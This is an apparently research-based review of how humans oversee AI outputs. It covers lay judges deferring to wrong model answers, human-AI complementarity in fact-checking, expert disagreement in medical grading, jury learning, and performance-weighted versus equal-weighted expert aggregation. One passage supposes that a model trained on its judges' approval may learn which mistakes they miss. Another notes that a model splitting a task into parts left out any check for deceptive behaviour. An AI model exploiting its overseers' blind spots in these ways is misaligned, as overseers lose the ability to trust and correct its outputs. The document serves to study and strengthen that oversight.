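In 72 conversations, people ended up with the right answer even though the model had answered the question wrong when asked directly. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer during the chat. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both. A more capable model might make the same mistake consistently, and people would then be unable to catch it by looking for contradictions.

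In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of things to look up. Those with the list got 73% of the questions right, and those without it got 74%. Ten people who researched without seeing any AI answer also got 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen one. Specialists who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to useful information.

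Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened to people who had been offered $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Someone checking the dosing trace might confirm the patient's age, the arithmetic and the recommended range, and grow more confident each time, though none of these checks tests the weight.

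Some of this deference is reasonable. Suppose a judge finds a warning sign that is five times as likely to appear in a wrong answer as in a right one. If the model is right 75% of the time, the sign lowers the chance that this answer is right to about 38%, and the judge should reject it. If the model is right 95% of the time, the answer is still about 79% likely to be right. The better the model, the stronger the evidence a judge needs before overruling it, and a lay judge is the least able to produce it. When the model is usually right, a judge who accepts everything will also look accurate, so an overseer testing assisted judges should score them separately on seed questions that the model gets wrong.

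### Which kinds of help work

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that a person and a model together can do better than either alone only if they make different mistakes and someone has a way to exploit the difference.

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, met both conditions in fact-checking. They used 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, which careful raters had already labelled as accurate or inaccurate. An AI checker with a search engine correctly judged 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of lay raters correctly judged 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the checker 60.5%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

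The researchers then tried ten ways to help the raters with the difficult sentences. When raters saw the checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on the checker too much. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. But the benefit disappeared as raters gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help began to make the raters' judgments worse.

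Xu and colleagues tried the same division of labour on a wider range of tasks and gained almost nothing. Across eight sets of questions, GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right and the lay majority got 49.9%. The best combination of the two scored 69.3%, and its 0.4-point gain over the model alone could easily be chance. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence didn't predict which ones.

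Showing people the model's two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3% on the questions where the model's confidence was lowest. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly.

Splitting questions into smaller parts and giving people the uncertain ones helped with story questions and fact-finding, but it hurt badly on the handful of GPQA questions where it was tried. It also did nothing for spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI, because the model divided up the topic of the conversation (gardening, for instance) and didn't include a question about whether the AI was acting suspiciously. An overseer who lets a model break a trace into parts for a lay judge runs the same risk, because the judge won't check the choice of weight if the model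 doesn't list it as a step.

### Where careful non-experts matched specialists

The best results for people without specialist knowledge come from a different kind of task. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, studied how people and language models code political texts, which means deciding whether each text fits a category, such as treating climate change as a security threat. For two of the topics, they compared five specialists with doctorates, three careful non-experts, crowd workers and 13 language models, all using the same written instructions on 20 texts per topic. Half were the texts on which the models agreed most, and half those on which they agreed least.

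| Agreement with the specialists | Texts the models agreed on | Texts the models disagreed on |
|---|---|---|
| Other specialists | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Careful non-experts | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| Language models | 89.5% | 56.4% |
| Crowd workers | 68.3% | 65.8% |

On the clear texts, careful non-experts agreed with specialists almost as often as the specialists agreed with one another. On the contested texts, the specialists often disagreed, so there was no settled expert view to match. Crowd workers came closest to the specialists on these texts, but with so few texts and specialists, this may be chance. The agreement figures also aren't corrected for chance and don't show that anyone was right.

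The "non-experts" were the three authors, all doctoral students in political science. They knew the field but weren't experts in the two topics, and they had more reason to be careful than the crowd workers. A lay judge hired for the purpose might fall somewhere between the authors and the crowd workers.

They probably did well because the instructions gave them most of what they needed. The instructions defined the category, and everything to be judged was on the page. In another task from the same study, clearer instructions raised the three coders' alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64. Spence and Brucks would predict a small gap between experts and novices on work this structured.

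Technical reasoning is different because the instructions can't list every possible error. A lay judge whose rubric gives the right weight to use in dosing very heavy patients could catch the error in the dosing trace as reliably as a pharmacologist. But someone has to think of that error before adding it to the rubric, and the next trace may contain one that nobody has thought of. The people who wrote the political texts also had no interest in how a coder would classify them, whereas a model trained on its judges' approval may learn which mistakes those judges miss.

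## The case for keeping experts' disagreements

Even the specialists in Nakamura and colleagues' study often disagreed about the contested texts. Recognised experts, tested judges, crowds and assisted lay judges can all be used to settle such disagreements with a single verdict. Some researchers argue that when qualified people differ for good reasons, the reference standard should record the disagreement instead. A single label hides how divided the judges were, and averaging their scores can produce a grade that none of them would defend.

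### Why qualified people disagree

Two pharmacologists can give opposite verdicts on the same dosing trace for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Source of disagreement | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | One pharmacologist misreads the patient's weight | A second look |
| Missing information | The notes don't say whether the kidneys are recovering, and each pharmacologist assumes something different | Adding the fact to the case |
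| Real uncertainty | Few trials have included very heavy patients, so nobody knows the best dose | More research and, until then, a probability |
| Different values or schools of practice | One pharmacologist accepts more risk to the kidneys for a faster cure | Deciding whose priorities should count |

Averaging experts' judgments works well when they differ because of careless mistakes, but makes less sense when they differ because information is missing. If two pharmacologists disagree because one assumed that the patient's kidneys were recovering and the other that they were failing, they answered different questions, and averaging their answers doesn't resolve either question.

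Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein sort disagreement by its form rather than its cause. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) summarises their categories. Level noise is a difference in how strict judges are on average, as when one pharmacologist fails 5% of traces and another fails 20%. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges react to particular cases. Two pharmacologists might both fail 10% of traces, but one fails those that risk kidney damage and the other fails those that might not cure the infection. Occasion noise, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein treat as a type of pattern noise, occurs when a judge's reaction depends on something temporary, such as tiredness.

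Occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times, can be large. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey that measured it in surgeons. On 12 of the 19 test cases, the surgeons reversed at least 20% of their answers.

If several judges grade the same items and some grade them twice, an overseer can measure how much the judges disagree and how consistent each one is, but these measurements don't show why they disagree. A pharmacologist who fails 20% of traces may be more careful than the other judges, may have misread the rubric, or may give more weight to kidney risks.

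"Noise" also means unwanted variation, and Dlugos and colleagues write that patients should get consistent care whichever doctor they see. People who want to keep disagreements can agree that variation from slips and bad days is unwanted, but they deny that a lasting difference between two defensible approaches is a flaw that should be averaged away.

### Three psychiatrists with three outlooks

The most detailed evidence for this position comes from a mental health study. Jafari and colleagues wrote 90 messages like those people with mental health problems might send to a chatbot, and had four language models answer each one, giving 360 answers. Three certified psychiatrists scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and the severity of possible harm. They had practised together for 90 minutes beforehand and didn't know which model wrote each answer.

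The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor. All eight values were below 0.40, a common threshold for poor reliability. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the values to between 0.223 and 0.556.

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, although the figure for answers that might reinforce hallucinations was slightly higher. On average, their scores lay 0.602 points from the mean for hallucinations, 0.598 for answers that might support suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm, and 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), the lowest figure. The differences between topics are small, but the gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance. An overseer would most want a dependable standard for dangerous topics such as suicide and self-harm.

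After the scoring, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for about an hour and found three different outlooks.

| Psychiatrist | Main concern | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the answer could hurt someone | 4.19 |
| B | Whether the person would keep talking and seek help | 3.76 |
| C | Whether the answer suited the person's culture and circumstances | 3.64 |

Their sharpest disagreement was about boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer conveyed the limits of an AI. Psychiatrist C gave a high score only if the answer explicitly said that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 answers that A scored 4, C scored 163 as 2. A model trained on the average of the two scores, which is 3, would learn that those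 163 answers were mediocre, although A thought they were good and C thought they lacked something essential.

The steady gap between A and C also helps explain why Krippendorff's alpha was negative for this factor. If one judge always gave 4 and another always gave 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though each judge was perfectly consistent.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would have helped, because one psychiatrist would have had to give up a considered clinical view. They may be right about the underlying dispute, but a rubric with separate lines for facts and values could have isolated it. A and C could both check whether an answer includes a statement that it comes from an AI, and they disagree only about whether it should.

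### What three raters can establish

Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the study can't separate a school of psychiatry from one person's habits. Psychiatrist A put safety first, but another who did the same might have scored quite differently. Jafari and colleagues chose the three partly for their different backgrounds, which probably increased the disagreement. All three had trained in the United States. None of them scored the same answer twice, so some of the disagreement could be occasion noise, which is variation in one person's judgments from one time to another.

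The interviews came after the scoring, and people can invent reasons for what they have already done. Jafari and colleagues argue that C's scores were consistent because C gave the lowest marks for quality and the highest for potential harm. But they say in one place that 5 is the best score on every factor, and in another that a higher harm score means more harm. If 5 was the best score, C considered the answers less harmful than the other two psychiatrists did, which does not fit the account of C as the strictest.

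Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that other panels need to replicate it. The result shows that qualified experts can disagree consistently and for reasons they can defend, but it can't show how common this is, even within psychiatry.

Some of what looks like a clash of outlooks could also come from missing information, because the three raters may have been picturing different patients. Psychiatrist B said in an interview that raters have to picture the person receiving the answer, and that "I might imagine a different person than you do."

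### HealthBench and missing context

A much larger dataset lets researchers look for causes of disagreement across medicine. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, physicians judged whether model answers met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. They covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one of 34 criteria, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

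Borgohain and Mariathas first asked how much of the variation in the yes-or-no labels they could predict from who was judging and which criterion applied.

| Source | Share of label variance |
|---|---|
| The physician | 2.4% |
| The criterion | 15.8% |
| Left over | 81.8% |

The 2.4% means few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest, so level noise was low. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed about an answer, and it mattered more for whether the answer passed.

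Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as pattern noise and occasion noise, but their calculation has no separate term for the answer being judged, so the remainder must also include real differences between answers that met their criterion and answers that didn't. Their figures allow a rough correction. With yes-or-no labels, the variance due to disagreement is half the rate at which pairs of judges disagree, or 0.22 / 2 = 0.11. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for about 61% of it. About 23% of the total is probably real differences between answers to which the same criterion applied, which still leaves most of the 81.8% as disagreement.

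The small number of judges per case makes the rest hard to interpret. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of cases, so nearly every disagreement was one against one. Two physicians chosen at random would split 18% of the time over an answer that 90% of all physicians would pass, and 50% of the time over one that divided the profession evenly. A single split can't show whether most physicians would agree or the profession is evenly divided, or whether one of the two made a mistake.

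No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody can separate lasting differences between physicians from passing ones. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest that such passing variation, called occasion noise, could make up 20 to 40% of the HealthBench remainder, but this is a guess based on another field.

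They had more success with uncertainty. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations for whether anything was uncertain and, if so, whether more information could resolve it.

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

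Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed when grading an answer by 2.55. Real medical uncertainty barely changed those odds (odds ratio 1.01), possibly because physicians who know that the evidence is unsettled can still agree that a good answer should mention this.

This is useful to an overseer, who can add missing facts far more easily than settle a medical controversy. But the labels explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, so filling the gaps would leave most of it in place. Physicians also disagreed slightly more about criteria worded as value judgments, but that effect was tiny too. Borgohain and Mariathas could not predict from the text which cases would divide physicians. Their best attempt scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An overseer who wants to find contested items will usually have to ask more than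 one judge.

A smaller study of cancer care also found that missing information was a common cause of disagreement. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labelled 50 cases from a safety benchmark for AI in molecular tumour boards, where specialists choose treatments using a tumour's genetic profile. One oncologist matched the benchmark's labels on every case and the other on 34. Missing clinical information accounted for 7 of the 16 disagreements. The oncologists may also have understood the task differently, with one applying the benchmark's definitions strictly and the other following clinical practice.

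### How the two medical studies fit together

Scores in the psychiatry study depended heavily on which psychiatrist gave them, while HealthBench judgments hardly varied with the physician. This is partly because the questions took different forms. The psychiatrists scored broad qualities such as empathy on a five-point scale, which leaves room for personal standards, whereas the HealthBench physicians answered yes or no to narrower questions. The panels also differed, since the psychiatry study used three people chosen for their differences and HealthBench used 186 physicians.

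The 2.4% also doesn't rule out schools of practice. It measures strictness averaged over all criteria, so a physician who is strict about emergency referrals and lenient about communication would look ordinary. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for physicians who were consistently stricter on some criteria than on others, these differences accounted for roughly 8% of the total, about half of the share they had first attributed to the criteria. A and C differed in this way over boundaries. Such differences accounted for more than three times as much of the total as differences in overall strictness did.

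The studies suggest that missing information is the most widespread identified cause of experts' disagreements, though differences of outlook can dominate on particular questions. An overseer should therefore fill in the missing facts first and see which disagreements remain. Attributing every disagreement to outlook would excuse vague test cases and careless grading.

### Whether experts can describe their own standards

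Jafari and colleagues recommend that experts state their outlook before grading, so that the overseer can record it with each score. This works only if experts can describe how they judge and then grade that way consistently.

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) casts some doubt on both. Nine experts from language research and the IT industry scored business proposals based on patents. The researchers then tried to make a small language model predict each expert's scores. Without examples, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's only 2% of the time.

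The researchers next altered the model using a few scored examples and a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's written criteria to the description made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts and better for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising.

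About three months later, the experts scored some proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Every percentage Lin and colleagues report for this test is a multiple of 12.5%, so the sample may have been very small. Still, an overseer who treats a single score as an expert's settled view may be preserving a temporary opinion.

The model came closest to the experts on technical validity (36%) and was furthest from them on innovativeness (4%), which depends more on outside knowledge and values. These results come from one small model, and a larger one might make better use of written criteria. A failed prediction also doesn't prove that the expert was inconsistent. But the study is a reason to test an expert's stated outlook against their scores, and to have experts grade some items twice.

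### Storing the spread of labels

The simplest way to keep a disagreement is to store every verdict. If seven of ten pharmacologists pass a trace, the overseer records 70% pass and 30% fail, where a majority vote would record only a pass. A model can learn from these shares directly. If q is the model's predicted probability of a pass, developers can train it to minimise:

loss = −(0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q))

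This loss is lowest when q is 0.7, so the model learns how divided the pharmacologists were. With the majority label, the loss would be −ln q, which keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training would push the model towards certainty.

Which labels are kept also affects how well a system appears to perform. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of software that detects toxic comments. The software scored 0.95 in the usual test, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but only 0.73 when the researchers properly counted the labels of people outside the majority.

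In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and the researchers kept all five labels. On a yes-or-no version of the task, an AI judge scored 0.93 for agreement with the people's most common label when all five had agreed, 0.80 when three or four had, and about 0.76 when only two had. A single average would hide that drop. The lower scores don't necessarily mean the AI judge did worse on the hard items, because a label that only two of five people chose is a weak standard for anyone.

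How much you can learn from a spread of verdicts depends on the panel. With two judges, the share who fail a trace can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A spread also doesn't show who disagreed or why. The 30% of judges who failed the trace could be kidney specialists or people who misread it.

### Modelling each judge and choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues designed jury learning to show who disagrees. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people out of a pool of 17,280. The method has four steps:

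1. A model learns to predict how each person in the pool would rate a comment that nobody has rated yet. It works like a film recommendation system, combining the text of the comment with what it has learned about the person and the groups they belong to.
2. The overseer chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men.
3. The system draws many juries that fit this description and averages the predicted ratings within each one.
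4. The median of these averages becomes the verdict.

The system also shows how many of the juries would have decided differently, and it can find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction. A version given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement came from treating people as individuals, which is a reason not to assume that all psychiatrists of one school would grade alike.

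Sixteen online moderators designed juries that were more diverse than the original pool of raters, and these juries changed 14% of the system's decisions. This shows that the choice of jury affects the decisions, but not that the new decisions were better.

Gordon and colleagues suggest that the same approach could help when doctors disagree about a scan. But their pool had thousands of people, each of whom had rated at least 20 comments, and few specialist panels are that large. An overseer with three psychiatrists would do better to keep the three sets of scores and look at them directly.

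Jury learning also reproduces any mistake that its judges share. For questions of fact, an overseer should first use seed questions to decide who can sit on the jury, so that a minority using the wrong formula isn't treated as a school of practice. The overseer should then consider how to represent the disagreements that remain.

### When a model still has to act

Critics can object that keeping disagreements only postpones the decision, because a chatbot must still either remind a suicidal user that it is an AI or not, and someone must still choose a single dose for a patient.

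One reply is that an overseer can keep all the information until the decision and then choose according to how bad each mistake would be. The decision analyst Simon French makes a similar point about statistics in *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction* (2026). He notes that reducing a range of possibilities to one estimate loses information that someone may need later, and he sees reporting the full range as well as the estimate as the obvious compromise. When someone does have to choose, a loss function, which states how bad each kind of error would be, makes the values behind the choice explicit.

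Suppose the overseer takes the pharmacologists' 70 to 30 split to mean a 30% chance that the trace is unsafe. If approving an unsafe trace is ten times as bad as rejecting a safe one, approval has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3 and rejection an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The overseer should reject the trace, although most of the pharmacologists passed it. A majority label would have left out the disagreement that justifies rejecting it.

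But the calculation uses the share of pharmacologists in the minority, 30%, as the probability that they are right. That is a reasonable approximation if the pharmacologists disagree about a fact and are about equally reliable. If they agree on the facts and disagree about what matters, it makes no sense, because no unknown fact could prove the minority right.

Sometimes the disagreement suggests what to do. If experts split because they imagined different patients, the model can ask the user for the missing fact. Jafari and colleagues also propose sending contested items to a person or making the model more cautious. But a chatbot so cautious that it refers every distressed user elsewhere may cut off someone who has no other support.

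For some services, the overseer can choose an outlook that suits the setting. A crisis line might give more weight to psychiatrists who put immediate safety first. The choice is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, because the next user could be curious or in danger.

Jafari and colleagues point out that averaging is also a decision, because it determines which mistakes a model makes and who suffers from them. When an overseer chooses a jury or an outlook instead, other people can see the choice and challenge it. But this also lets the overseer keep changing the jury until the model passes, so the overseer should settle and publish the jury's make-up before seeing any verdicts.

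### Facts from experts, values from the people affected

If the remaining disagreement is about values, the overseer may not need experts to settle it. In *Whose Judgement?*, French (2024) considers whose uncertainties and whose preferences an analysis should use, and argues that the answer can differ with the type of analysis. The slides for French's talk *Why preference elicitation is not expert judgement* describe a division of roles in which experts forecast what might happen, the people affected and the decision-makers judge how much it would matter, and analysts run the process.

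French says that asking experts for these preferences is undemocratic and paternalistic when a decision affects society. He recommends consulting people through workshops, citizen juries, online forums and opinion polls. Each method has its faults, but he considers a combination of them more democratic than asking experts.

In the dosing case, pharmacologists could agree on these made-up forecasts:

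| Dose | Infection not cured | Kidney damage |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 8% | 8% |
| Lower | 14% | 3% |

A patient who considers the two outcomes equally bad should prefer the higher dose, because its total is 16 compared with 17 for the lower dose. A patient who considers kidney damage twice as bad should prefer the lower dose, because its weighted total is 20 compared with 24 for the higher dose. Pharmacology can't show which patient is right. If the overseer asks pharmacologists only which dose is better, their answers will mix their forecasts with their own priorities.

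The psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries divides in a similar way. They can estimate how often an explicit reminder would stop someone from relying too heavily on a chatbot, and how often it would drive away someone who needed to talk. Researchers could later check both estimates. Users, their families, and whoever is responsible for the service should decide how to weigh one harm against the other. Jafari and colleagues note that patients, carers and community health workers may have their own standards, and expect that including them would increase disagreement.

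French expects the same, since the people affected by a decision often differ about values far more than experts differ about facts. Separating the roles therefore won't produce a single standard that everyone accepts. The separation is also imperfect, because people often work out what they want only while someone is asking them, and the way an expert presents the options can influence the answer. French adds that the people responsible for a decision should hear about all the uncertainty that remains after an analysis, including whatever the analysts couldn't quantify.

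## Whether weighting judges by performance beats counting them equally

When pharmacologists disagree about a fact, such as which weight belongs in a formula, the overseer has to decide how much each verdict should count toward a single answer. Cooke's classical model gives more say to those who did better on seed questions, whose answers are already known, and often gives the rest none. Critics think counting everyone equally works about as well and takes far fewer resources.

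### The case for equal weights

The critics' position is older than the dispute over Cooke's model. *Combining forecasts*, a research review by Clemen (1989), concluded that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. A common explanation is that analysts have to estimate weights from limited data, and errors in those weights can reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it. Equal weighting ignores real differences in skill, but it also avoids giving a judge extra influence because of a lucky score.

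Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well Cooke's method performs on questions that were not used to set the weights. According to Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, Clemen tested this on 14 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in nine, which could easily be chance. Clemen compared equal weights to an index fund that stock-market experts never seem able to beat.

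Bolger and Rowe (2015) reopened the argument in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, summarise Bolger and Rowe's view as that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure, and that experts should instead discuss their way to a shared answer. Cooke (2015) objected, in a reply with the same title, that Bolger and Rowe had not used the extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe insisted in the title of their rejoinder that only experimental evidence would settle the matter.

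### How much of the lead survives on new questions

Much of the public data comes from the 33 studies described earlier. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them on the seed questions used to set the weights. The performance-weighted combined score (statistical accuracy times information) was typically 3.36 times as high as the equal-weighted one. But the analysts had tuned the cutoff to those same questions.

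A better test would use the target questions, but their answers seldom become known. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, setting the weights using some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. The result depends on how they divide the questions. Clemen left out one question at a time, which Cooke argues is unfair to performance weights.

Cooke's example is a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert had given heads an 80% chance and another 20%, so they did equally well and their combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert did better on the remaining tosses and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined chance of tails falls to 32%, and the analyst then tests that forecast on the missing tail. Leaving out a head likewise lowers the chance of heads to 32%, so the weighted forecast does worse on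 every toss than the 50% forecast from equal weights.

In 2008 Cooke split the seed questions from 13 large studies in half, using each half to set the weights and the other to test them. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of this result arising by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is about 0.005, and even that figure assumes that the two comparisons from each panel are independent.

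Colson and Cooke later set the weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended this to 49 studies, including the original 33.

| Test | Who ran it | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions used to set the weights | Colson and Cooke | 32 of 33 studies |
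| One question left out at a time | Clemen | 9 of 14 studies |
| Questions split in half | Cooke | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| 80% to set the weights, 20% to test | Colson and Cooke | 26 of 33 studies |
| 80% to set the weights, 20% to test | Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi | 42 of 49 studies |

Performance weighting still beats equal weighting on new questions, but by much less. In the 33 studies, the typical ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score fell from 3.36 to 1.44. In the Great Lakes study, it fell from about 14 to 1.02, so nearly all of the apparent advantage disappeared. Four of the 33 studies favoured equal weights no matter what share of the questions the researchers used to set the weights.

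Performance weights' remaining overall lead comes from their narrower, more informative ranges. On new questions in the 49 studies, the average statistical accuracy score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Both are respectable, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. In the 33 studies, performance-weighted forecasts had about twice the information of equally weighted ones, which corresponds roughly to ranges half as long.

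Someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises could reasonably choose equal weights based on the same figures. The test may also favour narrow ranges, because ten seed questions leave only two for testing, and a forecast whose ranges are somewhat too narrow can easily get both right. Colson and Cooke reply that small test sets weaken the test equally for both methods. That is true of random error, but a test that detects overconfidence poorly helps whichever method has the narrower ranges.

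The weights can also be unstable. A study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 seed questions. The 13 questions that set the weights could be chosen in 560 ways. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these splits, and for seven of them the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but not the particular weights in any one study.

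The quality of the best expert was the strongest predictor of success on new questions. In the 33 studies, the typical ratio was 1.54 when the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.05 and 1.14 when it wasn't. The number of experts and the number of seed questions made no clear difference.

### Skill or luck

Performance weights can't work if experts' scores differ only by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested whether they do, using a database of 530 experts, leaving out four who had not answered every seed question. For each question, they shuffled the answers among a panel's members, creating invented experts whose answers came from many different people. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels.

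The best members of the real panels tended to be better than those of the shuffled panels, and the worst members tended to be worse. If only luck separated the experts, the real and shuffled panels should have looked alike. The real panel's average accuracy was above the middle of the shuffled results in 42 of the 49 studies. It was in the top 5% in 20 studies, when only two or three would be expected by luck. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone might still explain the results in about a fifth of the studies.

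The shuffling test is good evidence that experts differ, but it doesn't show that the better scorers know more about their field. An expert who always gives very narrow ranges will score badly on many questions, and shuffling spreads those bad answers across the panel. So the lasting difference could be mostly in how experts express uncertainty, which matters less when a judge only passes or fails a trace. Shuffling also can't distinguish a poor expert from a good one who was tired all day, because tiredness would affect all their answers.

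### Gains that come before weighting

Cooke was an author of all these tests except Clemen's. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), from a University of Melbourne group that had worked mainly with equal weights, were more cautious in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*. They used answers from 58 people, in eight groups, to 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find at a given reef.

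The researchers compared several ways of combining the answers within each group. One was to average the ends of everyone's ranges, which is easy but can produce absurd results. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1 and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the full probability distributions keeps both possibilities.

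| Method | Median combined score of the eight groups |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, averaging the ends of the ranges | 0.14 |
| Equal weights, averaging the distributions | 0.41 |
| Performance weights, the same for every question | 0.50 |
| Performance weights that vary by question | 0.60 |

The biggest improvement came from averaging distributions, which needs no seed questions. Performance weights then added a smaller improvement, mainly by narrowing the ranges, but in some groups they made the best guesses less accurate than the median individual's. Hemming and colleagues call this second improvement modest and say it isn't guaranteed in other studies. They tested the weights only on the questions that had set them, so the real benefit may be smaller. They also found that scores are sensitive to single answers. One more true value outside an expert's ranges lowered the accuracy score from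 0.93, the highest possible, to 0.53.

Cooke and colleagues report a similar pattern for best guesses. The plain average of the experts' best guesses had a typical error 1.46 times that of the median of an equally weighted distribution, and 1.65 times that of the median of a performance-weighted one. Asking for ranges and combining them properly thus gave most of the benefit, even though the comparison favored performance weighting by using the same questions that had set the weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their average best guess was 533, while the true number was 200 and the medians of both combined distributions were close to it.

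In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) explains that averages of experts' best guesses can fail because extreme errors are far more common than a bell curve would predict. Cooke's simulations show that such an average may never settle, because another extreme guess soon shifts it. Adding more experts, or more diverse ones, can then make the average worse. Larger and more diverse panels do help when experts give probability distributions.

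This matters when an overseer asks judges to estimate a toxic dose, because one answer can be a thousand times too high. It matters much less for pass-or-fail verdicts or a five-point scale, where no single answer can be extreme enough to outweigh the others.

### Weighting verdicts

The case for weighting verdicts doesn't require elicitation data. Suppose one judge is right about 90% of traces, four others are right about 60%, and all five make mistakes independently. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, so the overseer would do better to listen only to the best judge.

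If faulty and sound traces are equally common, and each judge is equally good at both, the best way to combine the verdicts is to give each judge this weight:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

If each judge's vote is weighted by ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability of being right, a judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20. Four judges who are each right 60% of the time get 0.41 each, or 1.62 together. The best judge outweighs the other four combined, so the weighted verdict is also right 90% of the time. Six of the weaker judges could overrule the best judge if they all agreed.

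The overseer doesn't know p and has to estimate it from seed questions. A judge who is right 60% of the time will get 16 or more out of 20 right about 5% of the time. With four such judges, the chance that at least one does this is about 19%. The overseer would then give a lot of weight to a judge who was just lucky.

One protection is to pull every judge's score towards the typical score in the field. For example, if judges in the field are usually right about 60% of the time, the overseer could add 40 imaginary answers to each judge's record and count 24 of them as right. The table compares the methods for two panels of five. Four of the judges in each panel are right 60% of the time and got 12 out of 20.

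| The fifth judge | Plain majority | Weights from the raw scores | Weights from the adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time, scored 18 out of 20 | 79% | 90% | 89% |
| Right 60% of the time, scored 16 out of 20 | 68% | 64% | 68% |

In this example, trusting a lucky score does less harm than ignoring a real expert, and the adjustment avoids nearly all of the harm from both. It works this well partly because the example's numbers are favorable. The adjustment would give a real expert who scored 16 out of 20 on a bad day no more influence than the lucky judge.

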